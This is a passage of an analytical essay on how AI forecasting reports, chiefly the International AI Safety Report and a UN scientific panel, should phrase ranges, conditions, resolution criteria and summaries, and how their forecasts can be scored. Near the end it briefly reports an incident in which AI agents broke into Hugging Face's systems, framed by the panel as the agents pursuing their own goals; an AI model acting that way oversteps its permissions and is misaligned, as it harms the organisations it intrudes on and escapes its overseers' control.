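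This is a problem for AI reports, because nearly every forecast about AI depends on something as hard to predict as the storm surge. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, or a new training method could make every trend line obsolete. Authors who leave out such possibilities may gain some trust now, but they give a false impression of how much they know.

Ranges usually fail by being too narrow. The Safety Report's range of 2027–2028 for hours-long software tasks came from a single doubling time, so it allowed for less uncertainty than it appeared to, and both dates were too late. Writers should produce a range by varying the most uncertain input, and state how often they expect the true value to fall inside it.

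A narrow range for a yearly rate can also become very wide after a few years. Bengio and colleagues report that better algorithms let developers train equally good language models with about a third as much computing power each year, though the yearly factor could be anywhere from two to six. Over four years, a factor of two gives a 16-fold saving, three gives 81-fold and six gives almost 1,300-fold. The Safety Report gives a saving of 10 to 100 times by 2030 at the *upper* end of current estimates, but this fits the lower and middle rates much better. Authors can catch this kind of mistake by calculating both ends of the range for the final year.

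### Conditions and named forecasters

A condition protects authors only while readers remember it, and people dropped the "if" when they repeated both the glacier sentence and the UN panel's sentence on AI agents. One precaution is to make the condition the subject of the sentence, as in "Four more doublings would take AI to eight-hour tasks". A journalist would have to rewrite that sentence to remove the condition.

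People also have to be able to check whether a condition has been met. "If current trends continue" is hard to check because it could refer to investment, chips or test scores. A better wording is "if METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four to seven months."

Even when a forecast states its condition clearly, planners need to know how likely that condition is. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider judging the cause and the effect separately. Suppose a panel thinks a trend has a 70% chance of continuing. It gives AI a 97% chance of reaching a milestone by the end of next year if the trend continues, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 80%. If the panel prints all four numbers, officials who see the trend break will know how to change their plans without waiting for the next report.

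The Safety Report contains a partial example. Its superforecasters put the chance of a threefold speed-up in AI progress at 8%, but at 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. An official who sees AI reach that level can therefore use the higher estimate.

Naming the forecasters turns a forecast into a finding about what certain people believed, so "The median superforecaster gave 8%" will stay true whatever happens. A panel can legitimately use this wording to report probabilities it could not justify by itself, and readers can see whose record to check. But the wording also makes it easy for the panel to avoid responsibility, even though it chose which survey to print and readers will reasonably take that choice as an endorsement.

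Naming the source of a forecast is most useful when the report also gives the number of forecasters, the date of the survey and the spread of answers. A median of 20% could come from a group who all said about 20%, or from one whose answers ranged from 2% to 60%. A minister should draw quite different conclusions in the two cases about how much anyone knows.

### Resolution criteria

A resolution criterion is the measurement, source and date that will decide whether a forecast came true. Without one, people can agree on a probability and still disagree about what they are predicting. Budescu and colleagues cite an IPCC sentence that called a "large abrupt transition" in an Atlantic ocean current very unlikely (below 10%) this century. Two oceanographers could accept that probability and have different ideas of "large". Volunteers in the study also read "likely" as a higher probability when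 it described vaguely defined hot and cold extremes than when it described a particular rise in sea level, although other differences between the sentences may explain this.

A forecast can give a quantity and a date without fully specifying how it will be judged. The Safety Report cites a median forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. The sentence doesn't identify whose estimate will count, and data centre meters don't separate AI from other computing, so two careful analysts could easily report 6% and 9%. The FrontierMath forecast had a similar but smaller problem, because it was unclear which tiers of the test it covered.

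A measurement can also become unusable before the predicted date. METR already considers its results above 16 hours unreliable, and a benchmark's owner may change the questions or run out of money. Authors should therefore name the version of the test, choose a threshold that somebody will probably still be able to measure, and say what happens to the prediction if nobody can. "No result" is an acceptable outcome if they allowed for it in advance, but otherwise it sounds like an excuse.

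Even with a clear criterion, AI may reach the specified score without having the predicted effect on real work. Authors can reduce this risk by adding a second test that measures the effect more directly, such as how often maintainers accept AI-written code, but they then have to explain what they will conclude if the two tests give different results.

### The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

The OECD's scenarios in the Safety Report avoid most of these difficulties, because they describe plausible futures without predicting any of them.

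| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How it happens | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need a lot of human help | Current methods reach their limits, or investment falls sharply | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can use a computer and correct some of their own errors, but can't reliably learn new skills | Gains continue but shrink, and shortages of data, hardware or energy limit growth | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
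| Progress continues | Work as expert collaborators that do many digital tasks that take people a month | Larger training runs and new algorithms keep working | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and work like remote employees, though most still lag at physical tasks | Breakthroughs combine with AI's growing help in developing AI | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

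The scenarios are vivid enough to be useful in discussion. A minister can ask what the tax office would do with AI that works like a capable assistant, and then with AI that works like a member of staff. Some measures make sense in all four futures, such as training government evaluators or asking firms in official surveys how they use AI. The exercise can also reveal that a plan works only if progress stalls.

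Calling scenarios "plausible" doesn't tell a government whether to pay for a programme that is worthwhile in only some of them. Suppose a retraining programme costs €1 billion, saves €4 billion if AI progress continues or accelerates, and saves nothing otherwise. It is worth the money if those two scenarios together have more than a 25% chance. "Plausible" could mean 5% each or 40% each, so the government has to estimate the probabilities itself, with less expertise than the people who wrote the scenarios.

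Exact probabilities for such detailed scenarios would be hard to defend, but even a minimum probability would help. If the OECD had given each scenario at least a 15% chance, the programme would pass, because the two relevant scenarios would together have at least a 30% chance.

Measurable boundaries between the scenarios would help even more. Starting from the Safety Report's 30 minutes at the end of 2025, METR's time horizon would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in late 2030 if it doubled every seven months, and in the autumn of 2028 if it doubled every four. The slower trend therefore roughly matches the scenario in which progress continues, at least for software. A horizon still below about six hours in January 2028 would suggest that progress was slowing. With a few such markers, a government could prepare for several futures now and start the expensive measures only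 when one of those futures begins to look likely.

### The case against caution

A panel can easily qualify its claims too much. The evidence dilemma means that governments can't wait for certainty. An official with a budget deadline can't use a paragraph in which everything may or may not happen, and will turn to someone who sounds sure, such as a company or a campaigner. The panel's caution then protects the panel but leaves the official to decide on worse information.

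Vague claims also escape correction. The InterAcademy Council found that many of the 71 conclusions about future impacts in the summary of the 2007 volume did not mention a period or a climate scenario. One high-confidence conclusion was that forests in Central and Eastern Europe would become less productive and peatland fires more frequent. The committee remarked that such a statement may well have an 80% chance of being true under *some* set of circumstances.

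Both AI reports contain vague claims. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". According to the Safety Report's executive summary, progress until 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This is true, but the same could have been said of most technologies in most years.

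Caution can also produce errors. In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They thought the scientific values of restraint and scepticism lead researchers to play down alarming results, and that the IPCC had underestimated some changes for this reason. For example, the panel's 2007 projections of sea-level rise left out future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the models could not yet represent it. Anyone who took the top of that range as the worst case was badly misinformed, but the omission caused no scandal on the scale of the glacier affair.

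Critics punish exaggeration more than understatement, so authors who care about their reputation have a reason to understate. AI forecasts have already been too low for mathematics scores and time horizons. Mastrandrea and colleagues acknowledge that authors can word findings to avoid false alarms or to avoid missing real dangers, and that this choice changes what they emphasise. A panel that reports only effects that are almost certainly real will leave out many real effects that researchers have not yet measured well.

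The arguments against vagueness are good, but they don't apply to precise statements of uncertainty. "There is a 40% chance that AI will pass this test by December 2028" commits its authors to a specific claim, while "AI may soon do much of a programmer's work" sounds bolder but commits them to nothing. An official can also multiply the 40% by a cost.

Forecasters can reward this kind of commitment with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A panel that wrote "may" throughout would have no score, because it gave no probabilities. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Someone who says 80% and is right four times in five averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. If she is right only half the time, she averages 0.34. The score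 therefore penalises both false confidence and staying near 50% when the evidence supports a firmer forecast.

Authors who worry about understating a catastrophe can also state its probability separately from the loss it would cause. They don't need to inflate a 5% chance to get attention. As in the road-salting example, a 5% chance justifies any precaution that costs less than a twentieth of the loss it prevents. Inflating the figure would lead to the same precaution this year and damage trust later.

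Sometimes nobody can give a probability worth taking seriously, and publishing one would be worse than admitting that. The UN panel's decision not to estimate the timing of a severe loss of control is defensible for that reason, but the panel can still name the events that would change its mind.

### Rewriting a claim about weapons

The three flat sentences below are invented, and so are the probabilities in their replacements. The measurements come from the studies already described.

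A careless draft might read: "AI will soon let amateurs make a virus in the laboratory." It has no date, it does not define an amateur, and its authors could defend it forever. A better version would be:

> In the largest public laboratory trial, run in mid-2025, novices with AI did no better than novices with only the internet at three tasks that model part of making a virus. If researchers publish a similar trial by the end of 2028, using models from 2027 or later without safeguards and at least 320 novices in each group, the panel gives a 60–70% chance that significantly more of the AI group than of the internet-only group will complete all three tasks.

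The claim specifies a group size because Active Site's trial was too small to settle the question. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial with 320 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

If the forecast missed, officials would learn that those models probably did not double novices' success, though a trial of this size would fail to detect a true doubling one time in five. They would learn very little about people with scientific training. The miss would not be embarrassing, since the forecast included a 30–40% chance of this result.

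The most likely problem is that nobody runs the trial, because 640 participants would cost about $8 million at Active Site's cost per person. The forecast would then have no result, and the authors should state this possibility when they publish it.

### Rewriting a claim about capabilities

Suppose a panel in the summer of 2026 had drafted: "By 2028, AI will do projects that take programmers days." Most readers would take this as a promise about whole jobs. The panel could have written:

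> In May 2026, METR measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success on software tasks. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will reach 16 hours, or two working days, between February and September 2027. Allowing for a change in the trend, the panel gives an 80% chance that METR will have reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours by 31 December 2027.

The 80% comes from the earlier calculation, using a 70% chance that the trend continues. Sixteen hours was about the highest threshold METR could measure reliably at the time.

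A miss would be informative. If METR's best figure at the end of 2027 were 12 hours, the time horizon would have doubled about every ten months since May 2026. Officials could put that rate into the same formula and expect 16 hours in May 2028. Plans based on the forecast's deadline would be about four months early, which is a small error for most purposes.

If METR reported 16 hours as early as January 2027, the forecast would count as correct, but the doubling time would have been about 3.4 months, which is outside the stated range. The panel should then recalculate its later dates.

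### Rewriting a claim about jobs

The invented sentence this time is "AI will wipe out a third of young people's office jobs by 2028." It combines a guess about employment with a guess about its cause, and no official statistic matches it. The panel could replace it with:

> In June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations more exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Researchers do not know how much of this gap AI caused. Assuming the United States has no recession before June 2028, the panel gives a 70% chance that the same payroll records and method will show a gap of 20–35% that month.

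The gap grew by four percentage points in the 11 months before June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 28% by June 2028, near the middle of the range. The words "and method" matter because the Stanford team has already changed its method once.

A figure below 20% would show that the gap had almost stopped widening while AI kept improving, which would be evidence against a simple link between the gap and AI progress. A figure above 35% would show that young people in exposed work were falling behind much faster than before. Neither result would show how many jobs AI had destroyed, because some people who would have been programmers will be working as teachers instead.

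The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organisation that dates American recessions, often takes many months to announce one, so the panel might have to wait for a result. Low unemployment would be quicker to check but a bad condition, because if AI put millions of people out of work, the condition would fail and the forecast would have no result in the case governments most wanted to know about.

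## Which forecasts to include and where to put them

A carefully worded forecast can still contain a wrong number, and a sound one can mislead people if a summary leaves out its range. Authors therefore have to decide whether to include each risky claim and where to put it. The risky claims are those with a date, a large number or a superlative, especially if a journalist could quote them without the rest of the paragraph.

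### Five checks before publication

Someone other than the writer should take each risky claim through these steps:

1. Trace the number to whoever first measured or estimated it. The checker opens each document in turn, confirms that it contains the number, and notes what the researchers measured, when, and how uncertain they were. If five citations lead back to one estimate, the report has one piece of evidence.
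2. Test the number against a basic quantity that nobody disputes, such as a country's population or the present size of whatever will supposedly grow. The area in the glacier paragraph would have failed this test at once.
3. Delete the claim and reread the conclusion it supports. If the conclusion no longer stands, it needs more evidence or weaker wording. If nothing changes, the claim can probably stay out of the summary, though planners may still want it in the body.
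4. Read the claim alone, as a headline, without its condition or the sentence before it.
5. Suppose that the claim misses, in one direction and then in the other. Ask who would have acted on it and what the error would cost them.

Forty such claims at two hours each would take 80 hours, or less than three for each of the Safety Report's thirty or so writers. Somebody should also compare the summary with the body after the last edit, because errors can enter late. The UN panel's 1940 became 1945 between the two.

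### The checks applied to a claim about computing power

Bengio and colleagues open their section on future capabilities with a box of key points. According to one, developers could train their largest models with 125 times as much computing power by 2030 before running into firm limits on energy, chips or data.

The box gives no source for this number, and the body of the section has a different one. Training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues until 2030, according to the body, the largest models could use roughly 3,000 times as much as today's. Five years of fivefold growth gives 5⁵, or 3,125, while three years gives 5³, or 125. The most likely explanation is that somebody counted three years instead of five, although the box may use a separate, slower forecast. The two figures differ by a factor of about 25, and a reader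 can't tell which one to use.

Cost is a basic test of both. The same section puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million. At that price, 125 times as much computing would cost about $63 billion, and 3,000 times as much would cost $1.5 trillion. Chips will improve, and if a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, those costs fall to about $11 billion and $265 billion in five years. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a projection of $770 billion for all capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026, so the larger figure would mean spending about a third of that on one model. That is possible, but it makes money a more obvious limit than energy, chips or data. The body text includes a warning that nobody knows whether investment will continue at this level, but the sentence in the box leaves money out.

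Deleting the claim would not change the section's main conclusion, which is that AI will probably keep improving, though how fast is very uncertain. Evidence from algorithms, data and announced investment also supports that conclusion.

Headline writers would probably turn the claim into "AI power to grow 125-fold by 2030". Many people would think this means AI will become 125 times as capable, and almost everyone would mistake a statement about what is feasible for a prediction.

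The box's number could prove too high or too low. If investors lose patience and computing grows only 50-fold, critics will call the number hype, and a government that approved power stations because of it may have built too many. Even if computing follows the trend in the body exactly and keeps growing fivefold a year, it will pass 125-fold at the end of 2028, two years early, and a government that relied on the box will have too little power.

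The number should come out of the box, and the 3,000-fold projection should stay in the body, next to its condition and its cost. Readers can spot this problem without knowing how AI works.

### What belongs in the summary

Readers should be able to tell at a glance whether a statement is a finding or a forecast. The Safety Report mostly manages this by putting current capabilities and capabilities by 2030 in separate sections. In the UN panel's preliminary report, one of the main takeaways in the chapter "Findings by domain" is that the field is advancing towards "orchestrated agentic networks and, ultimately, self-improving systems". This is a forecast without a date or a probability, but its position makes it look like something researchers have observed. The panel's September brief is more careful, separating what the summer's incident shows from what might happen later.

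No conclusion in a summary should depend on a single forecast. The Safety Report's executive summary contains no predicted test scores or task lengths, so nothing in it had to be retracted when AI reached the predicted FrontierMath score years early. The UN panel took more risk by supporting its summary's statement that AI agents have "significant implications across all industries" with one projection about software tasks and two examples from scientific research. If the software trend stalled, the part about the future would have little support left.

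When a number does go into the summary, its range and conditions should go with it. Both reports sometimes do this and sometimes don't.

| Report | Body | Summary pages | Does the qualification survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Progress by 2030 could range from a stall to rapid acceleration | The same range, with a reason for each outcome | Yes |
| Safety Report | AI completes half-hour software tasks about 80% of the time | AI can "reliably complete some tasks" of about half an hour | No |
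| UN panel | AI cuts the work of screening research papers by roughly 60% in some settings | The same figure, with "may" and "in some research settings" | Yes |
| UN panel | Automated laboratories produce over ten times as much data | Automated laboratories discover materials over ten times as fast | No |
| UN panel | Task length doubled every 6.6 months, then every 4.6 months after October 2024 | Task length has doubled every four to seven months | Partly |

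"Reliably" is the worst of these changes in the Safety Report. An assistant who fails one task in five isn't reliable, and Bengio and colleagues write in the body that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professions to let AI work alone. More officials will also read the shorter version than the body.

The laboratory claim shifts from the number of measurements to the rate of finding useful materials. A laboratory that makes ten times as many measurements doesn't necessarily find useful materials ten times as fast, because most of the extra measurements may be of useless materials.

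The UN panel's estimate that task length doubles every "four to seven months" covers an older, slower rate and a newer, faster one, as the chart in the body shows. Over two years, doubling every 6.6 months makes tasks about 12 times as long, and doubling every 4.6 months makes them about 37 times as long. An official who sees only the range might reasonably take it as uncertainty about one rate and plan for the middle, without knowing that the recent evidence was near the fast end. Adding seven words, such as "and nearer the faster end since 2024", would have fixed this.

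### Expiry dates and interim updates

The Safety Report has a single evidence cut-off, December 2025, but many of its claims rest on older evidence. Its range for improvements in algorithms, for example, comes from a 2024 study. A date beside each risky claim, along with a date for its next review, would help readers more.

The second date should depend on how fast the subject changes. A time horizon that doubles every 4.6 months grows sixfold in a year, so a finding about it will be badly out of date before the next annual report. One simple rule is to review a finding after one doubling time. A time horizon based on evidence to December 2025 would then be due for review in spring 2026. By that May, when METR published its 3.1-hour result for Mythos, the Safety Report's figure of 30 minutes was too low by a factor of six. A figure for the share of Americans working in kinds of jobs that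 didn't exist in 1940 can safely go several years without review.

Sometimes a short warning is enough. Both reports cite a test in which AI agents beat human researchers on two-hour engineering tasks but did less well on eight-hour ones. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that AI has improved since then, so the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". Bengio and colleagues omit this warning, although they caution that the test leaves out many difficulties of real research.

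For larger changes, both bodies publish between their main reports. Bengio (2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) wrote in his foreword to the Safety Report's first Key Update that significant changes can happen within months or even weeks. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, promised to keep the full report's high standards. The first update, on capabilities and their effect on several risks, came out on 15 October 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025). The second, on safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025).

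Updating the report between editions is a good idea, but the timing could have been better. Officials waited more than eight months after the January 2025 report for an update, then received two updates and a new edition in under four months. A summer update would have been more useful to anyone still relying on January's evidence.

The UN panel can react faster. In July it listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among possible subjects for its thematic briefs. Its first brief, on 21 September, was instead about the AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version" in time for a meeting of world leaders. The Safety Report's second update had gone to an advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries and three international bodies (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).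 Publishing faster leaves less time for review, and a mistake in a hurried brief would hurt the UN panel as much as one in its annual report.

When a brief covers one subject, people may also ask why the panel chose it. Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the choice of this incident and to the panel's framing. They argued that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with AI models and neglected established remedies such as corporate liability. They also criticised the panel as opaque.

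The criticism of the framing is only partly fair. Tucker and colleagues are right that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put the emphasis on the agents' own goals, which it called the "more insidious and grave concern" in its press release. But the panel also called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the incident. It could answer the question about its choice of subject more easily if it followed a rule that anyone could check. For example, it might promise in advance to publish a brief whenever an AI system causes a serious security breach or a measurement passes a threshold in the last report.

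When authors update a forecast, they should keep the original probability and date next to the new ones so that readers can still score the original forecast.

### Scoring past forecasts

A panel that gives probabilities can publish its average Brier score, on which lower is better. Suppose it gave two events chances of 80% and 30%, and both happened:

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

The average is 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, because the confident success did not make up for the bad miss. Two forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster, and even twenty would give only a rough idea.

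The Brier score can also fail to show an error in timing. The Safety Report's forecasters gave even odds of AI reaching certain FrontierMath scores by 2027 and 2030. A 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whatever happens, so theirs would not show that AI had got there years early. If they had also given a 10% chance of AI reaching the higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2026, that forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.81. Authors who want to learn from their errors should therefore print probabilities for several dates.

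Bengio and colleagues review the Safety Report's record in one sentence, writing that developments since January 2025 have "largely remained consistent" with the rapid trajectories in the first edition. But the first edition treated slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as possible without giving odds, so almost any year would have matched one of them. "Largely" also implies that something didn't fit, and they don't say what.

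A tally of individual claims would tell officials much more. This is how five claims from the February 2026 edition looked in December:

| Claim | Type | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds of 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030 | Forecast | AI apparently reached it within months |
| Hours-long software tasks by 2027 or 2028 if the trend continues | Projection | AI reached it in spring 2026, as the trend sped up |
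| AI gives "substantially more" help with weapons development than the internet | Finding | Holds for written and computer-based tasks, but a laboratory trial found no clear difference |
| No effect on overall employment | Finding | Researchers still see no clear economy-wide effect |
| AI uses 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030 | Forecast | Not yet due |

Progress came sooner than both dated claims about capabilities predicted. An official could therefore move the report's other capability dates somewhat earlier. The adjustment should be modest, because one unexpected acceleration probably explains both errors. Nothing in the table justifies a similar change to the claims about jobs.

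### The record of climate projections

Climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), compared 17 projections of global temperature, from models published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming observed afterwards, and found that ten matched it.

They then allowed for climate projections' dependence on assumptions about future emissions, which modellers can't be expected to know. When they judged each projection by how much warming it predicted for a given change in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, 14 of the 17 matched what happened. The best-known miss was a 1988 projection by James Hansen of NASA. Its central scenario predicted too much warming, mainly because methane and some industrial gases increased less than he had assumed. His model's estimate of how much warming a given increase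 would cause was about right.

This gave climate scientists a factual answer to the charge that their models always exaggerate. It was also a fairly demanding test, because anyone can look up the projections and the temperatures.

AI panels can't copy the climate method directly. A climate model contains physics that researchers can test separately from the emissions assumptions. The time horizon projection contains only a starting length and a doubling time, so if a scorer corrects the doubling time afterwards, the projection will look right whatever happened. Panels could get closer to the climate method by projecting from inputs to results, such as by stating how much a test score should rise if training compute grows fivefold. If compute then grew only threefold, a scorer could still check whether they had understood how compute affects scores.

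### Whether a tally helps opponents

Authors may reasonably fear that a published tally will give their opponents a list of misses. Somebody will post only the worst row of the table.

But opponents have never needed a tally to quote forecasts selectively. In 1998 Patrick Michaels, a climatologist who opposed strong climate policy, showed a committee of the US Congress a comparison of actual temperatures with only the highest of Hansen's three scenarios. Hansen had called the middle scenario the most plausible. A complete record doesn't prevent this, but it lets journalists and officials look up what a critic left out. That matters because seeing one miss beside 29 successes should raise a reader's trust.

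Authors can also misuse a tally by reporting only the predictions that came true. *The State of AI Report 2026* is an annual review of the industry by Benaich (2026), an investor in AI companies. In its introduction, he writes that he makes predictions every year and later grades them. This is a good practice, but the three past predictions he mentions there all came true, as one would expect in an introduction. A panel should set the list of claims before anyone knows the outcomes, and publish the full list.

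Forecasters can also cheat by including easy forecasts. If the panel with an average of 0.265 added twenty forecasts at 99% and all of them came true, its average would drop to 0.024 without any gain in skill. Hausfather and his colleagues dealt with a similar problem by comparing each projection with the assumption that temperatures would not change. AI forecasts should be compared with a simple extension of last year's trend, since an assumption of no change is too easy to beat.

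Outsiders should grade the forecasts where possible, or at least be able to repeat the grading. One of Hausfather's co-authors, Gavin Schmidt, directs the NASA institute where Hansen built his model, but the group published its data and code.

A tally may also show that a panel is bad at forecasting. If its forecasts of job losses are less accurate than a straight-line extrapolation for several years, the panel should stop publishing them and explain why. Its opponents will welcome that, but governments will no longer rely on forecasts that were no use to them.
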